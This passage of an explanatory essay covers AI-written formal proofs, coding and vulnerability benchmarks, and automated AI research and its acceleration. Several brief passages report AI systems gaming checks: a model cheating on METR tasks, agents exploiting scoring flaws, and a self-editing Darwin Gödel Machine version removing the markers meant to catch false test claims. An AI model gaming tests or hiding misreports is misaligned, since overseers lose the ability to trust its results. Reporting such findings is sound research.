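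The group wrote an abstract specification of what each operation does, then a more detailed version that a computer could run, and then the C code. They proved that the C code does only what the detailed version allows, and that the detailed version does only what the abstract one allows. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, such as the rule that no two objects in memory overlap. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before this stage of the proof began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144.

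The seL4 proof assumed, among other things, that the C compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code were correct, so the project still runs tests.

Even a small change to the kernel could take a lot of work to verify. When the developers added a faster way for programs to reply to one another, they altered less than 5 percent of the code, but *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that verifying the kernel again took around a person-year. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, counts this kind of maintenance among the biggest burdens of formal proof, since a small change to one data type can affect many proofs. Most commercial software changes every week, so few companies considered proving it correct.

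### AI has made proofs much cheaper

In September 2026, two researchers reported in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that Claude agents working under their direction had verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used mainly for teaching.

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the kernel | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
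| What the proof is about | C code | Compiled code, on a detailed model of the processor |
| Who wrote the proof | People | AI agents |
| Effort | About 25 person-years | 102 days, two people |

The agents' subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including some rented computers. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor model.

If both researchers worked full time, they spent just over half a person-year. The fairer comparison is with the roughly six person-years that the seL4 team thought a second proof of the same kind would take. By that measure, AI reduced the effort about tenfold, and the new proof also covers lower levels of the machine. The effort was about a forty-fifth of the seL4 total, but that ratio overstates the saving because the total includes designing the kernel and inventing the methods.

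Other projects report savings of a similar size or larger. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote and verified security software, including the encryption protocol that protects web traffic. The verifier settled 49,280 proof obligations, and supervising the agents cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* describes a verified garbage collector, the part of a programming language that reclaims unused memory. Agents wrote all of the code and proof, more than 100,000 lines.

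Engineers have treated verification as an extra cost for sixty years. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues, from one person's work with a fleet of agents, that the economics change once agents write code faster than anyone can read it, because their output is then usable only if a proof checker can verify it. This is plausible for code with a specification, but most software has no formal specification to check against.

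### Writing the code and the proof together

The xv6 agents proved an existing program correct. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested the harder task of writing a new program together with its proof in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where someone describes a program in English and gets code with no guarantee that it works. One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of zeros and ones. The specification requires the output to be a valid list whose value equals the sum of the two inputs.

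The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. On most tasks, each of nine models had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after a failure.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

People usually quote the right-hand column, which is reasonable here because the checker identifies the correct solution, whichever model wrote it. Dafny was easiest partly because its integers have no size limit, whereas a Verus proof must also show that no number becomes too large for the machine. The benchmark's developers suspect that models did worst in Lean because they had learned it mostly from mathematics.

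On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the reported success rate rose in just over a year from 68 percent with one model to 96 percent with several combined. The best single model reached 89 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent gain comes from combining models.

These were 2025 models working on problems that usually need fewer than 100 lines of code. The kernel and the garbage collector show that agents could handle far more a year later, at least with experts directing them.

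### Passing the tests and being accepted

Most coding agents work without proofs. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, times human experts on each task and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this length grew from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that.

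METR then estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is so wide because only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In June 2026 METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on the tasks. The supply of long tasks with trustworthy scores now limits the measurements.

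A task in such a benchmark ends when the work passes an automatic check, but in a real project a maintainer, someone responsible for the code, decides whether to accept it. METR (2026) compared the two standards on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that check whether a proposed change works. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, nearly all of which had passed the tests. Nobody told the maintainers which changes came from AI.

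The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model approved as often as the humans would score 100 percent. Even so, the models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test results. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

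Many of the rejections were for poor style. Others were for more serious faults, where the change broke another part of the program or failed to fix the intended problem. The tests had missed these faults in the same way that ten tests missed the fault in the charger.

The models were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas human programmers revise their work after comments. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR does not regard the gap as a fundamental limit. But newer models have not closed it on hard problems. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built a benchmark around what maintainers would accept. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the leading model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 percent on the hardest part of the benchmark.

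Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seems to have mattered little in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found a good change for only one of them.

Human review could become the slowest step as agents write more code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change, and calculates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. This is a useful second check, but other checks are still needed to catch the rest.

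### Finding flaws and fixing them

Security flaws are a good test of the idea that automation goes furthest where checking is easy. Many flaws let an attacker make a program write outside the memory it should use. A computer can confirm a claimed flaw of this kind by running the program on an input that triggers it. According to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models' scores on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding such flaws, rose from under 20 percent to over 85 percent between early 2025 and 2026.

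In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had found two versions before. Anthropic also searched open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

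| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Critics count even fewer repairs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, who reviewed Anthropic's public ledger for the security company VulnCheck, found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the figure of 629 includes every patch that maintainers have released, even if they never replied to the report, while the 217 includes only entries with the status "fixed". It adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the company's sharp tone.

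The choice of how to count fixes matters most when measuring the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 11,813 new findings and 15 new fixes since early September. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) quoted 421 patches from Anthropic's dashboard in September, and by that measure maintainers released 208 more in about two months. Repairs were continuing but were far behind. At that pace, maintainers would need over three years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws, even if no more arrived, though some of those reports will need no patch.

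A shortage of people causes part of the delay. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Companies working on their own code were quicker, and used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

A crash can show that a bug exists, but deciding whether the bug is a vulnerability also takes judgment about what the program is supposed to guarantee its users and who can reach the faulty code. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity. The other nine were still awaiting a verdict. The security firms had confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but they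 count any real bug, including those that maintainers don't intend to fix. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

Repair is also harder to check than discovery. A single input can prove that a flaw exists, but a good repair has to block every input that exploits the flaw without changing the rest of the program's behaviour, and no number of successful runs can prove that it does. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two leading models on repairing six serious flaws in real software and found that they seldom succeeded completely. Some patches blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take. Others passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place or changed what the program did.

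So AI advanced fastest on the step that was easiest to check, as Socher's fifth premise predicts, and the backlog moved to the next step. Anthropic had more than 37,000 possible flaws, but people could review only a sixth of them.

### Who says what the program should do?

A proof would settle whether a repair works, provided that somebody has written down what the program should do. Some requirements take almost no work to specify because they apply to nearly every program, such as staying within its own memory and never dividing by zero. Much of Philipp's security software has a proof of only this general kind. Such proofs are valuable because they would have ruled out the memory errors that account for many of the flaws on Anthropic's public list. They would not have caught the flaw in the messaging program Rocket.Chat that let people skip the login and act as administrators, because ruling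 that out requires someone to specify who may do what.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who worked on the vericoding benchmark, is optimistic about this division of labour. He envisions a person writing the specification, an AI writing the code and the proof, and a checker as short as 300 lines confirming the result, so that people would not have to read the code or the proof. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) compares the task to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise.

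The specification would still have to be right, and writing a correct one is difficult even for experts. The abstract specification of seL4 runs to 4,900 lines. While proving that a more detailed specification matched it, the team made about 500 changes to the two documents, roughly half of them because of bugs. A proof attempt can expose a specification that contradicts itself or that no sensible program could meet, but it can't show that the specification describes the wrong behavior.

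A specification can also be too weak. If `middle` only had to return one of its three inputs, a program that always returned the first would pass. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were badly translated from another language, many of them by AI. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) studies how AI-written code can pass the verifier even though the proof establishes very little.

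AI already helps to write specifications. A typical instruction to the xv6 agents was to "specify and prove" the operation that closes a file, so the agent wrote the first draft of the specification. The researchers made the larger decisions, such as which concepts to use, and rejected some of the agents' proposals. Programmers have known for decades what closing a file in Unix should do, which is an advantage many projects lack. Cryptography has a similar advantage because published standards define the correct outputs.

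If one AI writes the specification, the code and the proof, an initial misunderstanding may carry through all three, and the checker will still accept the result. But an AI can also help find gaps in a draft specification by writing a trivial program that meets it. The specification's author can then see what is missing. The models in the vericoding experiment did something like this unprompted, giving trivial solutions whenever the specification allowed them.

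The repaired `middle` has a different kind of gap. If two sensors break and both report −999, the middle reading is −999, and the function correctly returns it. An AI could easily have asked beforehand what the charger should do in that case. Whether it should stop at once or keep charging slowly depends on whether the battery runs a toy or a hospital ventilator, and on who is responsible for the consequences.

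## AI research on AI: experiments that are themselves code

To test an idea for a better language model, a researcher changes some code, trains a model with it and checks the score. An AI agent can do all of that from a command line. But nobody can prove in advance how well a trained model will perform, so researchers have to measure it, as they do with a battery. AI research therefore falls between software and the laboratory sciences. Unlike a new electrolyte, a better model may also be better at doing research.

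### What one training run can tell

Training starts from random numbers, so the same code gives slightly different scores with different sets of them (different "seeds"). The nanoGPT speedrun, a long-running community contest, shows how much this matters. Contestants compete to find the fastest recipe for training a small language model down to a loss of 3.28, where loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

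Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes a version of the contest for AI agents, in which a recipe counts only if eight runs average below 3.27859. A recipe that only matches the target has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. This implies that single-run scores have a standard deviation of about 0.0013.

If an agent tests 300 useless changes with one run each, the luckiest will appear to lower the loss by nearly 0.004. To detect a real gain of 0.002 80 percent of the time, while accepting 5 percent of useless changes, the agent needs about five runs of each version. For a gain of 0.001, it needs about 20. As the easy improvements run out, the agent uses more and more of its computing budget to distinguish small gains from luck.

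Scale is a harder problem, because repeating the experiment doesn't help. A training run on 10,000 chips for 90 days uses as much computing as 259 million five-minute experiments on one chip. Developers can't test each idea at that size, so they test it on small models and hope that the benefit carries over to large ones.

Sometimes it doesn't. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how to train a strong model using only the unreliable labels that a weaker model provides. The score is

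(P − W) / (S − W)

where P is the performance of the strong model trained this way, W is that of the weak model, and S is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 agent-hours, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But Anthropic found that the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size it sells, and the agents had also exploited flaws in the scoring that the researchers had not foreseen.

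### A paper that passed peer review

The AI Scientist covers more of the research loop than most systems. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built it with university researchers, including Recursive's co-founder Clune, and they described it in Nature in March 2026. The system proposes ideas in machine learning, searches the literature for similar work, writes and runs the experiments, plots the results, writes the paper and then reviews it with a separate component. The first version, in 2024, cost about $15 in computing per paper.

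In 2025 the developers picked three papers written by a later version of the system and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as planned. The paper tested whether an extra penalty during training helps a network combine familiar parts in new ways. The penalty didn't help, but the workshop was looking for papers about ideas that fail.

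Workshops accept far more papers than main conferences do, and the developers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. They also found mistakes, such as a citation that credited a famous network design to the wrong person. The experiment shows that one system can get from an idea to a finished paper that experts find competent. It is weaker evidence that the system can discover anything, because reviewers judge a paper mostly by reading it and rarely repeat the experiments.

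### Recursive's three records

Recursive avoided that difficulty by choosing targets that a computer can score.

| Task | Measure | Best earlier result | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat | Bits per byte after five minutes of training (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Seconds of training to reach a loss of 3.28 | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average score on 235 GPU kernels (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

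Bits per byte measures how many bits a computer would need to store each byte of new text, using a model's predictions to compress it. With Recursive's model, 1,000 bytes, or roughly 1,000 letters, would take 911 bits, compared with 937 for the earlier record. Several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had set that record together.

The speedrun gain is only 2.8 percent, but people had already set 83 records there, and the company says recent human improvements were of similar size or smaller. The company's timings also vary slightly from machine to machine.

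A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip, and is unrelated to the kernels of Lean or seL4. On this benchmark, 0.5 corresponds to well-optimised standard code and 1.0 to the chip's estimated best performance, so Recursive closed 18 percent of the remaining gap. Socher says nobody on the team had made a career of writing such kernels.

When the company published the results in June 2026, it said it had chosen these tasks because they return results quickly, with clear metrics and fairly little random variation, and because people can harden their checkers against reward hacking. Wei lists similar properties in his verifier's law. The records are therefore good evidence that automated research works under favourable conditions, but weak evidence about research where people disagree over what to measure.

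Socher's team found minor reward hacks in the best earlier NanoChat entry, removed them, and ran the cleaned version on ten seeds before making the comparison. Nvidia helped check the kernels, and Socher says "pretty much all" of those results held up. A few hacked kernels could not explain the record, because raising the average from 0.699 to 0.754 would have taken about 43 hacks if each had raised a kernel's score from 0.7 to 1.0.

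The system changed the model's design as well as its settings. One of its largest NanoChat gains came from adding lookup tables for pairs and triples of neighbouring words or word fragments, and feeding the results into the part of the network that relates words to one another. This helps the model remember common phrases with little extra computation. Similar techniques already existed. In another test, the system started from a basic, older design and lowered its score from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte, slightly better than the community's best. The company notes that the system may not have rediscovered known techniques independently, since its language models may have been trained on text describing many of them.

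### 153 attempts at the same problem

Prime Intellect tried to find out how much an agent's results depend on its model. It did 153 runs with agents based on 18 leading models, using a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Each agent had eight GPUs, no internet access, and a starting recipe that needed 3,290 steps, compared with the human record of 2,600.

| Model | Steps in its best run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
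|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising. Fable's lead of nearly 200 steps is much larger than that 54-step gap, but its best run also lasted 8.7 days, compared with 2.9 for Opus. Fable and Opus were still the top two when Prime Intellect gave every model the same amount of time or the same number of experiments.

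Almost every model found the same good ideas, but the stronger ones did better because they ran their experiments more carefully. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds, returned to old failures after the recipe had changed, and removed earlier improvements that no longer helped. When Fable could find no single change that lowered the count, it began testing pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together.

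The agents' instructions gave a slightly high estimate of the random variation. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and those runs cluster near the top of the results. In 42, the agent also discovered that graphics chips give slightly different answers even with the same seed, a fact the instructions deliberately left out. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller differences between two recipes by comparing them on one seed, without using more compute.

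None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. This surprised the company, which could not tell whether the models or the contest explained the result. The history of human entries suggests that the contest partly explains it. By March 2026, people had made the timed version of the speedrun about 31 times as fast. Ideas imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of known ideas a factor of 3.0, and new inventions a factor of only 1.6. But about a third of the later human records relied on inventions, so a researcher who never invents anything would eventually fall behind.

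### Choosing the next experiment

Those habits are part of research taste, which developers have tried to train directly. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a language model proposed ideas, an automated system carried them out, and the results went back to the model. Within ten rounds, an evolutionary search, which keeps the best ideas and builds on them, cut one nanoGPT training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. On a second task, improving a model after its main training, the search found a method that scored 69.4 percent, compared with 48.0 percent for a standard one. However, most of the models tested stopped finding better ideas early.

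Reinforcement learning worked less well. It raised the average quality of the ideas but not the quality of the best ones, because the model settled on simple changes that reliably gave a small gain. Training that rewards the average teaches a model to favor the wrong ideas, since research depends more on the best idea than on the average one. Most laboratories would rather have nine useless ideas and one that improves a model by 8 percent than ten that each improve it by 1 percent, even though the second set has a higher average.

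Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste separately from coding skill in *TasteVal* (October 2026). On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a person or a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can do one part of ideation, deciding what to try next, although the people who set the tasks had already chosen the questions.

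Such tests can easily overstate a model's ability, as an earlier comparison shows. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and asked Claude models to propose a next step after seeing only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's step 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been a good one, it preferred the models' steps only about 20 percent of the time. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the model would beat the researcher overall only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's steps were detours.

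### A system that edits its own code

Every experiment described so far is automated research in Socher's sense, because the system improves something other than itself. He notes that many people already call the NanoChat work recursive self-improvement, but he disagrees.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues described in 2025, goes part of the way towards recursive self-improvement. Its name refers to a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a program may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the change is an improvement. Nobody knows how to prove this for a useful AI system, so Zhang's group used tests instead.

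The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that can edit its own code. It keeps an archive of past versions. In each round it picks one, looks at tasks that version failed, proposes a change to the agent's code and tests the result on programming problems. Versions that still work go into the archive, even if they score lower than their parents, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one later. Over 80 rounds, the score on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that produces several solutions and chooses between them. A variant in which the program that proposed the changes stayed fixed did worse, so some of the improvement came from the agent getting better at modifying itself.

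However, the machine never changed the language model inside the agent. It rewrote a few thousand lines of code around that model, which another company had trained at enormous cost. The machine also hacked its reward. The researchers wanted it to stop claiming to have run tests it hadn't, and they used special markers in the agent's log to detect false claims. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers. Schmidhuber's machine would have rejected that change if someone had managed to specify what honesty requires.

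### Does better AI speed up AI research?

Full recursive self-improvement could happen today only at the companies that train the leading models. Anthropic says that it hasn't happened there yet but that Claude already speeds up the work. At each release, the company asks its new model to make some training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. These multiples depend heavily on how slow the original code is, so they are a poor measure of how fast real training has become.

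Surveys are harder to interpret. In March 2026, the median of 130 Anthropic researchers estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would make Anthropic indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but employees who did everything, including thinking and going to meetings, four times as fast, which it considers very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, because of its small sample and its framing, and because people are bad at estimating their own speed-up. Anthropic itself expects that the true figure in March was somewhat lower than four.

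In the autumn METR looked for better evidence. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people, and studied internal data on computing, hiring and the test scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models at about twice the pace it kept from March 2024 to October 2025. The published estimates are:

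| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The measure combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible reasons why the last figure is lower. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

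Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. METR could say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it took no payment, so there is little reason to suspect bias. But readers have to trust its judgment on evidence that METR itself says had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that the public figures mostly concern tasks with clear answers.

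The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

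### When a feedback loop speeds up

Better AI does research faster, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, so a doubled pace does not by itself mean that progress will keep accelerating. A simple model shows which effect is stronger.

Let *r* be the number of times that capability doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. One doubling of capability then requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. Suppose also that AI does all the research and that its speed rises in proportion to its capability. The research then goes twice as fast after each doubling, and each doubling takes

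2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. For *r* = 1.2 this is 0.89, and progress accelerates. For *r* = 0.7 it is 1.35, and progress slows down even though every generation of AI is better at research than its parent. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

| Doubling | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 10.7 months | 12 months | 16 months |
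| Fifth | 7.6 months | 12 months | 39 months |
| Tenth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 174 months |
| All ten together | 6.3 years | 10 years | 53 years |

Good's intelligence explosion corresponds to the first column. If that pattern continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years, so the model must fail at some point. The growth is also less sudden than the word "explosion" suggests, since after five doublings the accelerating case is only a year ahead of the steady one.

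*r* can be large even when ideas are getting harder to find. In Bloom's study of computer chips, the number of researchers rose about 18-fold while the density of chips kept doubling roughly every two years. That is about four doublings of effort for more than 20 doublings of density, which makes *r* about 5. Each researcher achieved far less than before, but a machine whose research speed rose in step with chip density would still have accelerated rapidly. The value of *r* for AI is uncertain, partly because nobody agrees on what counts as one doubling of capability. METR's assessment can't determine it, because a single change of pace could come from a large *r* or from a one-off gain when agents took over the coding.

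### Waiting for chips

The model leaves out computing power. An AI researcher who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for training runs to finish, and a company's agents have to share its chips. Anthropic says the supply of chips and electricity might stop the trend, and expects computing power to determine the speed of research if AI ever takes it over completely.

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with a formula of this kind:

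research speed = *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*)

*L* is research labour, human or artificial, *C* is the computing available for experiments, and *a* measures how much labour matters relative to computing. If better AI increases *L* while *C* stays fixed, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − *a*) times as long as the last. When the two inputs matter equally, *a* is ½, and an *r* of 1.2 makes each doubling take 1.26 times as long as the last, compared with 0.89 times when *a* is 1. Progress then slows down instead of accelerating, and *r* has to exceed 2 for it to speed up.

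Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies this formula to METR's result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI progress comes partly from more computing for training and partly from better methods. If methods used to provide half to two-thirds of that progress, and computing grows no faster than before, methods must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. With *a* at ½, labour must have sped up by the square of that, roughly six to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, and notes that this is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, given the doubts about such surveys.

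The formula may overestimate what AI can do, because it lets enough labour make up for any shortage of chips, whereas a thousand agents with no chips to run experiments on would achieve very little. It may also underestimate AI, because it treats every experiment as equally useful. If Opus 5.5 gets as much from one chip as the best experts get from 2.3, then better taste has the same effect as buying more chips. If that efficiency kept rising with capability, *C* would in effect grow too, and the loop could accelerate at a lower *r*. The TasteVal result therefore matters more to the dispute about computing than gains in coding speed do.

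Companies also keep buying chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so this finding is a weaker answer to the objection than it would otherwise be.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

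Patel argues that an AI company mainly wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and will use one that nobody can explain. The ability to solve well-defined problems by persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields would therefore be enormously valuable in AI research, even though medal-winning mathematicians regard it as secondary.

Patel's example is the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, says people could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already worked out why attention, its central mechanism, was useful. If many other inventions also only require combining known ideas, AI that can do this could make a lot of progress without ever having a profound new idea. Patel also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of the company's research and development, up from under 1 percent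 six months earlier. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Nathan Lambert, who has led the later stages of training for open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, is more doubtful. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that models have become central to building their successors, but expects friction to cancel much of the benefit. Automated research is good at lowering a single metric, while the developers of a leading model have to balance many competing qualities. Each additional agent also contributes less than the one before, and because a company has a limited number of chips, people have to argue over who gets them.

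Patel and Lambert disagree more about what comes after 2026 than about 2026 itself. If Cotra is right that a tenfold gain in labour produced a twofold gain in progress, then most of the extra labour was wasted, as Lambert would expect, but a twofold gain is still very large, as Patel would point out. The speedruns also fit both views. Agents achieved a great deal by recombining known ideas, but in a contest where they only had to lower one number. METR's finding somewhat favours Patel because it concerns a whole company rather than a contest, but it doesn't show whether the gains extend to qualities that benchmarks miss.

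Eryk Salvaggio, an artist who writes about technology policy, objects to how such forecasts frame the subject. In *Challenging the Myths of Generative AI* (2024), he calls the belief that more data and computing will cure the faults of today's systems a myth that directs attention to an imagined future and away from what the systems do now. The results of 2026 have since made scepticism about the technology itself much harder to defend. His point about framing holds up better. The term "self-improvement" suggests a machine that gets better by its own standards, but people decided what counted as better in every experiment described here. Recursive chose its three benchmarks, and Anthropic chose its safety problem. An AI company can also set a goal that suits its own business and call the result progress in general.

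### From training runs to other sciences

Socher's fourth premise is that people can apply a system that is good at AI research to other sciences, and Anthropic expects the same of any AI that could fully automate its own development. The speedrun results give some reason to believe this. The agents that did best measured the noise in their results, repeated doubtful ones and returned to old failures when conditions had changed. A battery chemist needs the same habits. An additive that did nothing in one solvent may work in another, and a chemist who permanently ruled it out after one bad batch of cells would repeat the weaker models' mistake.

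But the agents developed those habits when they could run a great many experiments, whereas a hundred electrolyte tests in a row would take eleven and a half years. A laboratory can test many cells at once, but then it has to choose them all before seeing any results. An agent that is used to trying something and seeing what happens would have to plan much further ahead, and may not be good at it. It would also lack a single measure of success, like the model's loss in the contest, because an electrolyte that lasts longer may catch fire more easily.

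Researchers could test the premise directly by training one of two copies of a model on AI research, then giving both the same electrolyte problem and the same budget of cells. None of the experiments above did anything like this, and TasteVal, the best measurement of taste, consists entirely of AI research tasks.

AI research could help the other sciences by producing better general models, even if its habits don't transfer. A chemist would then benefit like anyone else who uses the next version of Claude. The size of that benefit depends on whether the new models are better at chemistry, but the scores that show Anthropic's progress doubling come mostly from tasks with clear answers that a computer can mark.

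## Simulation and automated laboratories

A system that does research on small language models can test an idea in five minutes. In chemistry it would need slower sources of evidence. Socher names four "pillars" for his Eureka machine: existing knowledge, measurements of the world, simulations and physical laboratories. A swarm of agents would use them roughly in that order, starting with what people already know and have measured, then simulating what they can't measure yet, and running a physical experiment "if all else fails" or at the very end.

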